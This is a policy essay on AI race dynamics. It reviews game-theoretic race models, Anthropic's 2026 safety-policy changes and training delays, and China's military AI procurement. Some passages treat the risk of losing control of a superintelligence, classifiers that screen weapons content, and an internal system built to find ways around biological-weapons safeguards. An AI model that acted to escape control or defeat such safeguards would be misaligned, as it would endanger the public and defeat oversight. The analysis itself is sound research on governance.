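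The results so far assume that only the winner's system could cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution, because part of the danger is outside its control. Suppose enmity is 1, neither state knows its capability, and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's. Each state then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's system mattered, provided neither was already taking every precaution. This version is probably closer to the real situation, since a country that gets help with military AI may well deploy the result whether or not it is ahead.

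### What three racing labs would do

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a timeline, which the models discussed so far lack. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models competing AI companies, which he calls labs, during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

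Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Three things then change together:

- Capability grows faster when a lab spends more compute on research. It also speeds up by itself, because better models help with the research.
- Safety knowledge builds up with time. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.
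- The hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe might happen, comes partly from having a powerful model in use and partly from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both.

A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months with dangerous models in use. In Gan's main case, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the added danger. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

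Gan measures the value of a month's delay by how much it reduces the total hazard. Labs bound by a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would keep delaying until another month reduced the hazard by only 0.0025. A racing lab stops delaying much sooner, when another month would still reduce the hazard by 0.083. This is partly because each of three labs ignores the two-thirds of its hazard that falls on the others. But it is mostly because each fears losing the commercial prize to a rival, since a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

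| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The bottom row is close to a ban on capability research. The takeoff still finishes because the labs' compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. The middle row may be closer to what governments would accept, and its chance of catastrophe is still nearly one in two.

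Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. More competitors again raise the chance of catastrophe, from 53 per cent with two racing labs to 81 per cent with four.

None of these numbers is an estimate of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the value of a head start so that racing labs would choose the 50 per cent research share he had assumed. The top row of the table is therefore an input, and the model adds the comparison with the other rows.

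That comparison changes with the inputs. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance from racing is below about 11.8 per cent, the labs would not choose a 50 per cent research share however much a head start was worth, and the calculation no longer works. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 10 per cent. Gan replies that the figure in his model should be higher because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

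#### Publishing everything

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. All the labs work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research also changes the shared hazard and the shared timetable together, so each lab faces the same trade-off as the whole industry.

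Gan's labs slow down because they can't pull ahead, since the others immediately learn whatever one of them learns. Being level would not be enough to slow them down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which seems to contradict Gan's, level teams can still get ahead by cutting corners, and they are the most dangerous rivals. When the gap between them is zero, *D*/*e* is zero and so is safety. This difference is a problem for anyone who wants to sell chips for the sake of parity, since two countries with equal chips can each still try to pull ahead.

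Real releases fall well short of what Gan describes. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up again. An open-weight model, for instance, lets others use a developer's finished work without revealing what the developer is working on next. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. His result would extend to the United States and China only if both countries published everything that could give them an advantage, including military research, and each believed the other had done so.

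#### The White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

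Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. The audits might make labs spend more on safety, but he expects the benefit to be limited. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent by taking compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 per cent.

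Even so, a drop of more than 20 percentage points is a large gain for an agreement that does not limit speed. It is unclear whether the agreement would raise safety spending anywhere near fivefold, and the model does not cover how well auditors would do their job.

The same effect limits what countries can achieve by sharing safety methods. When Gan makes safety research 25 per cent more productive, racing labs respond by speeding up, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 66 per cent instead of the 63 per cent it would have reached at the old pace. Across the cases he tries, the extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the response can cancel the gain altogether when rivals had been avoiding the most dangerous versions of a technology and an improvement makes them willing to use one. Sharing safety methods is still the form of help that these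 models support most clearly, but it can't replace a limit on speed.

### When restraint pays

In some models, rivals hold back out of self-interest, without anyone enforcing a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety has reached.

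The outcome depends on the risk of disaster if both firms race. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. At risks in between, either racing or going slowly can last. Much as in Jervis's Stag Hunt, both firms would prefer to go slowly together, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

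Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, while safety advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Steady restraint is possible once the effective rate of disaster reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium once that rate exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

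When the firms show restraint, the leader waits at the safe level until the laggard catches up, and the two then advance together. Only the more advanced firm creates danger in this model, so helping the laggard catch up adds no danger directly. It might encourage restraint, since a leader is more willing to wait if the wait is short. But a leader that is already far above the safe level will keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

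Restraint also depends on whether each side can see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new AI system until they deploy it. The longer they can hide it, the further a firm that cheats can get before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. Secrecy therefore makes this race more dangerous, whereas it can make the race in older models safer. The results differ because teams in the older models choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards. Governments can react, so the newer result is probably the better guide when they are trying to keep an agreement.

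Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each either race to build superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence, while one that pauses and still wins has no such risk. The most important number is the harm from losing control, measured relative to the value of a safe win. A harm of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

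Their formulas show how high this cost must be before each state prefers to pause. The figures below are for their main case, in which the loser gets nothing and a small lead counts for a lot. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score.

| | Two level states | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

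One model predicts that two evenly matched states will race if the harm from losing control of AI is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they will pause if each trusts the other to do so. When one state is ahead, the laggard is the main obstacle to a pause, because its chance of winning is only 12 per cent if both pause but 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses. It will pause with the leader only if the harm is at least 3.6.

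In this case, narrowing the gap makes a joint pause easier to keep, because the laggard has a fair chance of winning without taking risks. But it also makes the former leader less cautious. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would pause on its own once the cost reached 1.4, while a state with a level rival would do so only at 8.9. Equal rivals can therefore make a pause work if they trust each other, but are more likely to race without that trust.

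Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very damaging, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Most of it comes from the United States and Britain, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Public worry and official statements are also weak evidence of what a government would give up in a race it thought it could win.

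The model also assumes, generously, that a state that pauses removes all danger and can still win. Such a pause is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban.

### What the models take for granted

States can't attack their rivals in any of these models. If a long lead gave China a reason to strike American data centres, as Katzke and Futerman fear, a wide gap would be more dangerous than *D*/*e* implies. Leaving out such attacks favours the victory argument and makes the models an unfair test of the parity argument, which rests largely on preventing them.

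Most of the models also treat a state or company as a single decision-maker. But in the United States, companies decide how much to spend on safety, while officials decide which chips may be exported. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians compete in their own contests, and an election may matter more to them than a danger that seems many years away.

Models of a race also commonly assume that being careful always slows a developer down. This holds for a long test before release, but less so for work that makes a weapon reliable enough to use, which competition could even encourage. Competition would do less to encourage precautions against rare disasters, because a general might never notice they were missing.

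Another problem is that nobody knows how to turn a lead of four to eight months into a value of *D*, or how to measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. The models can help predict whether a sale of chips would increase or reduce safety, but not by how much. Even the direction depends on how hostile the rivals are, how much a small lead matters and whether each side can see and respond to what the other does.

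Finally, most of the models take each side's capability as given, so they leave out any decision to help another side. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) is an exception. In its model, a leader shares some discoveries in return for a laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. In all of the models, competitors cut corners because the equations reward it. Finding out whether real companies do the same requires evidence about their conduct.

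## What AI companies did with their safety commitments under competition

The models predict that a developer with close rivals will take less care. Outsiders can seldom see how much care a company takes, but they can check whether it weakens its public commitments. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026 with its competitors in mind, but still delayed its next model that November.

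### The pause pledge

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired each level of dangerous ability with safeguards that had to be ready first. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, included a level for models that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had to make such a model hard to misuse and protect its weights from criminals and other attackers without state backing.

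If those safeguards were late, Anthropic had committed itself to three steps:

1. It would look for a stopgap that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
2. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one. If the problem was theft, it would delete the weights.
3. It would not train another model as capable as this one or more so. If a model still in training reached that level, training would stop until the security was in place.

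Under a footnote in its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without similar ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge how great the overall risk had become and press the US government to act. So the company had never promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, although many readers thought it had.

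Anthropic met the first real test of the pledge without stopping. In May 2025 it switched on the stronger safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for weapons-related content). Anthropic (2026) said it had done this at "reasonable costs", but it expected the next levels to be much harder. For example, a company would probably need help from national security agencies to protect its model weights against the most capable state hackers, and the research organisation RAND had judged that level of protection "currently not possible".

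### What replaced it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with a list of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It does not promise to follow the second list if other companies do not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

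The company still promises to delay in some situations, which it lists in an appendix on competitors. These situations involve "highly capable" models, which currently means models that could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happen in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
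| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the leader's strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The second is the strategy of a Stag Hunt player who cooperates once it trusts the others to do the same.

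The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the dangerous situation in the models. Suppose three developers adopted the same appendix and were about level. If all three had strong safeguards, each would have to keep up with the other two, which could help them stay careful. If none did, none would have promised to wait, and the appendix couldn't make them stop. One careless developer near the front would release the others from the second promise, and that developer could be Chinese.

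In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. But an advance commitment is meant to take some of that choice away from managers who are under commercial pressure when the decision arises.

### How much of this was competition

Anthropic's leaders said that competitors had influenced the decision. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He didn't think one-sided commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

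The company gave two further reasons in its announcement. One was that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive. A company that paused on such evidence would have had trouble persuading anyone else to pause.

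The other reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but it said that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little headway with the federal government. Rivalry between states probably contributed to this shift, because a government determined to win a race is less likely to pass rules that would let its companies slow down together.

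Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but said it would keep the safeguards it already had. It also took on new duties, including publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it wants to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models are dangerous too, its board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

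Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals. One was to build a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

The February change is good evidence that competition weakens promises, but it does not show that Anthropic did less safety work. The change's effect on other companies may matter more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would be the race to the bottom that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

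### The delays of 2026

AI companies can slow down despite competition, as two did in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice that year and shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training in August.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company.

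On 30 November Amodei announced a longer list of measures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

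Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Anthropic was also holding models back from customers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Tech Trenches, the company is holding back only some newer models until it has better classifiers to catch misuse.

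All this conflicts with the simplest prediction of the models. It better fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which enough danger can make a leader slow down even if its rivals don't.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason for the delay. Much of it was for protecting the weights, and a company whose weights are stolen also loses its lead. Six weeks spent on better security could be worthwhile even if Anthropic cared only about staying ahead. A delay spent entirely on alignment would be stronger evidence that the company was giving up some commercial advantage.

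Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can tell how large the sacrifice was. No outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it had recently put off pretraining for more than a month. It also warned them there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

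The blog's author accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he points out that the company kept selling. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence about the delay because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

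*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a similar argument in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's evidence that Anthropic was racing included deals for $500 billion worth of compute, heavy spending on speeding up its own research, and the February policy. Amodei answered with choices that had cost the company money or slowed it down, among them the Mythos delay, strict filtering of biology questions, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can spend more on safety every year and still devote a smaller share of its resources to it if its spending on getting ahead grows faster.

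The published figures don't show which is happening at Anthropic. In its 2025 policy, the company expected security work to take up 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. In November 2026 it gave the number of people it was moving, not a share of its staff, and that number covered alignment and monitoring as well as security. Neither figure gives the share of compute that goes to safety research, so Gan had to assume it.

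### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

If rivals are the obstacle, one remedy is to bind them all at once. Amodei called for a slowdown in September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he presented the November announcement as its second part. In it he asks for a law with five elements:

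- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block those they judged too dangerous.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of an employee.
- The law would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones.
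- It would include measures to control the pace of development.

Anthropic has started doing the fourth on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is allowed. It wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The gap between those figures roughly measures how much competition matters to Anthropic. The company will wait two weeks alone, but would accept four to six times as long if its American rivals had to wait too. In Gan's model, too, a common rule achieves far more than restraint by one lab. Tech Trenches is less impressed by the 14-day wait, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

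The White House Accord brings the main American rivals together but sets no limit on speed, so a company that waited 60 days would be as likely to fall behind its competitors after signing as before.

Amodei also hopes to influence rivals without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Anthropic adopted its safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

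The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence, and that building them pushes others to move faster. If Anthropic's standards are too low, as he believes, spreading them isn't worth a faster race. He adds that Amodei accepts that a company can lead on safety from second place. But according to Calvin, Anthropic said after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, almost any safety measure that made a company lose its lead would be self-defeating.

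### What safety costs

How much a company or country loses by being careful depends on which precautions it takes. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the safety laws then under discussion, such as California's SB 53. These laws mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties and report what they find.

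He first estimated the cost of the tests. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar ones, and he put their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a big company because it pays higher salaries. He guessed that OpenAI's next major model would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much.

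People at AI companies told him that most of the burden of safety would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of laws. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, so after spending 2 per cent on safety it could still train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best.

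Alexander's figures for the tests are plausible, but they allow for very little delay. He treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. On that scale, 1 per cent of compute is worth two or three days and 2 per cent is worth three to six. Anthropic's six-week delay would be like losing between 12 and 23 per cent of its compute. That overstates the loss somewhat, since staff and chips can do other useful work while a training run waits, but the loss is still far more than 1 per cent.

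Alexander also counts the cost of testing for danger but leaves out the cost of responding to it. A test costs little if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer may have to hold it back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or assign a sizeable part of its staff to building defences. The laws he describes are cheap because they don't generally require either step. Amodei's proposal could cost much more because it would let regulators block a model.

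Some safety measures would help the United States in a race. Alexander mentions rules on securing model weights, which also keep out Chinese spies, and tags that track where chips go, which would make smuggling harder. He thinks selling advanced chips to China could damage the American lead far more than any safety law under discussion, because it could cut the compute advantage to about two to one.

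### Rivals at home and abroad

People who oppose safety rules in the United States usually cite China. Anthropic's account of its own decisions gives China a smaller part.

| Decision by Anthropic | Which rivals it cited |
|---|---|
| Dropping the pause pledge | "Competitors" and other developers, with no country named |
| Holding back Mythos | None by name; Amodei said it cost part of a lead of several months |
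| Delaying pretraining | American companies first, then Chinese ones |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | China |

Amodei's explanation of the November delay shows why American rivals are a more immediate concern than Chinese ones. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese models.

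Anthropic's February policy complicates its argument that keeping China far behind would make American developers more careful, because the policy suggests that American rivals are already close enough to rush each other. Tighter export controls wouldn't widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, even if they held China back.

If a federal law made every American developer wait 60 to 90 days, none would lose ground to the others, only to China. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length while China kept up its pace, a lead of six to 12 months would last two to six generations of models. The lead would probably last longer, because developers could carry on with other research during the wait. Chinese developers also learn a good deal from American models, so they might slow down too if there were fewer new ones.

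## China's reasons for building military AI, and outside arguments for a strong Chinese programme

American companies and officials often cite China as the reason to develop AI quickly. Chinese officials make their own security argument, that the United States is ahead and a threat, so China must not fall further behind.

In the defence white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2019), the Chinese government accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority". It warns that China is at risk of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in military technology. It admits that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is far behind the world's best, and concludes that China must put more effort into modernising it.

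China's nuclear policy helps explain this fear. In the white paper, the government promises never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep only as many as its security requires. A country with a small arsenal has particular reason to fear an attack in which American AI found most of its launchers and American defences stopped the few missiles left. The government doesn't make this argument about AI in the white paper, but it does complain that an American missile-defence system in South Korea upset the regional balance. China's arsenal has grown since 2019, which makes such an attack harder.

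Governments write white papers partly for foreign readers, and this one also includes a promise that China will never seek hegemony. The PLA's requests to suppliers are a better guide to its plans.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gives it modern machines, and informatisation connects them through networks and data. "Intelligentization" adds AI, which is supposed to interpret the data quickly enough for commanders to act on it.

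Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of war. The PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by hitting its sensors, communication networks and command posts, and it wants AI to help find these weak points. For example, software might combine satellite images with radio signals to pick out a ship, then send its position to a missile unit before the ship has moved far.

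The three researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines, or to counter American satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software that would predict social unrest from news and social media, or make realistic fake videos.

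Like many armed forces, the PLA also wants software that advises commanders. It has an additional reason to want it, because its leaders don't trust their own officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such software could lead to miscalculation and escalation. An officer whose superiors already doubt him may also find it hard to overrule the software.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritises the shift to intelligentized warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes. PLA researchers expect AI-assisted battlefield command to be the next big step, but the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes it as distant.

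### Civilian companies and the army

China's big defence companies have struggled to develop the technology this kind of warfare needs, so the PLA increasingly buys it from civilian firms. These purchases are part of military–civil fusion, a policy of moving technology in both directions between the armed forces and the rest of the economy.

CSET found 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Only 338 of the organisations won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were newer kinds of supplier that declared no state ownership, but state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading suppliers.

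Progress on the policy has been slow. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang notes that the PLA's newspaper complained in 2019 that civilian participation was slow and had stalled in some regions. The new plan promises better "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the military. Tang takes this as a sign that the old obstacles remain, but he thinks the PLA could become much stronger if the government overcomes them.

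Chinese AI companies operate from day to day as businesses, not as branches of the army. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes them in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* as commercial rivals struggling to survive. But he accepts that the government can direct Chinese firms when it thinks important national interests are at stake. Someone who helps a Chinese company therefore can't be sure that the PLA won't benefit, however commercial the company's aims are.

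The PLA doesn't always need a company's cooperation, because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which Chinese and foreign military units can download. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts over 100,000 models that people have built from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

### Evidence that the army uses commercial models

Researchers have learned about the PLA's interest in Chinese commercial models mainly from procurement notices, patents and scientific papers.

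The most specific evidence comes from procurement notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for a DeepSeek system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a simulated network for practising hacking and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and be capable of "intelligent attack".

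These notices are a tiny part of what the PLA buys. In a Jamestown Foundation report, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over six months for DeepSeek-based tools. The platform they searched publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or millions in six months. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but couldn't verify all the notices Jamestown had seen.

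Chinese military researchers have also borrowed from American AI by training their own systems on the answers of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Reuters reporters found this by reviewing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in an investigation that Aaj News reprinted as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. The two American companies had helped Chinese military research without intending to.

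None of these documents shows how well the systems work or whether troops use them. A notice records what a unit asked for, but researchers often can't find out what the unit received. The PLA also keeps classified projects out of public notices. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the projects they found had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. Outsiders can't easily check these findings, because the notices are no longer online and the team withheld references to individual notices.

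PLA researchers also have doubts. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army artillery academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large to run on small drones. The experts preferred V3 for that purpose, but said it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other Chinese analysts worried that enemies could manipulate an open model, or that officers wouldn't be able to tell why it had recommended an attack.

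The documents are good evidence that the PLA wants to use commercial AI and is trying it out, but they contain little information about how much stronger this has made it.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

An army can want AI for drones and translation without its government trying to build superintelligence. The newsletter ChinaTalk presents the disagreement over China's aims as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic says Beijing used to favour narrow applications such as facial recognition and driverless cars, and that its much-promoted AI "megaproject" cost only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. The believer replies that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed developing artificial general intelligence. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal.

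Spending figures support the sceptic. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. Adding the highest estimate of Chinese government funding that year, $56 billion, still leaves the Chinese total at less than a quarter of American private investment.

Graylin also thinks the two countries have different goals, with American companies pursuing general intelligence and Chinese ones putting "good enough" AI to work on a huge scale. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million users a day, and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. He puts Chinese models only two to three months behind American ones, a smaller gap than most published measurements show, but his argument about priorities doesn't depend on that figure.

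These priorities make China less likely to rush to build superintelligence. But China could still become much more dangerous in a war over Taiwan without it, because armed forces gain little from a model until they have tested it, trained people to use it and connected it to their other systems. Graylin says that the US military can take over a year to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that it planned its operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old, and he thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. Probasco and colleagues also warn that America's lead in models doesn't guarantee that its forces will be better at using them.

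### The argument for a counterweight

Outsiders who see some good in a strong Chinese programme mostly mean AI in general. They don't usually want anyone to arm the PLA, but China's policy of military–civil fusion makes it hard to strengthen Chinese AI without also strengthening the PLA.

One argument for a strong Chinese programme is that no country should have a monopoly on advanced AI. A country with a monopoly might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and even if the US government has good intentions today, they wouldn't bind a later president. A Chinese programme close behind the American one would keep the United States in check, much as the Soviet bomb ended the American nuclear monopoly.

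Some also point to how the United States already uses its power, such as by imposing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. One critic imagines the United States using AI to automatically sanction people around the world whose opinions or activism it considers unacceptable.

A Chinese programme would do more to limit American power abroad than at home. Chinese models give other countries an alternative to American suppliers, and a secure Chinese deterrent would make it harder for Washington to threaten Beijing. But neither would protect Americans from a president who used AI to stay in office. Such a president might welcome a strong Chinese programme, because it would be an excuse for secrecy and emergency powers.

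The Chinese programme would also have to be strong enough to prevent an American monopoly, but not so strong that it could create a Chinese one. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, so nobody can say how much help would be enough. In several of the race models, a smaller gap between hostile rivals also makes both of them less careful.

Graylin doubts that a lasting monopoly is possible, because competitors copy software quickly. If he is right, China doesn't need outside help to prevent one.

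### The argument that China would be more careful

DMMF, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why many people took it for granted that China would build artificial general intelligence even if Western organisations stopped, and what evidence supported this. One person replied that it was far from obvious. They said Chinese leaders already seemed worried about global catastrophes and showed no sign of wanting to conquer any of the western Pacific except Taiwan. They added that China might even be a better guardian of the world's safety than the United States.

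This is mainly an argument for Western restraint. It supports a strong Chinese programme only if someone will build superintelligence anyway and the only choice left is who builds it.

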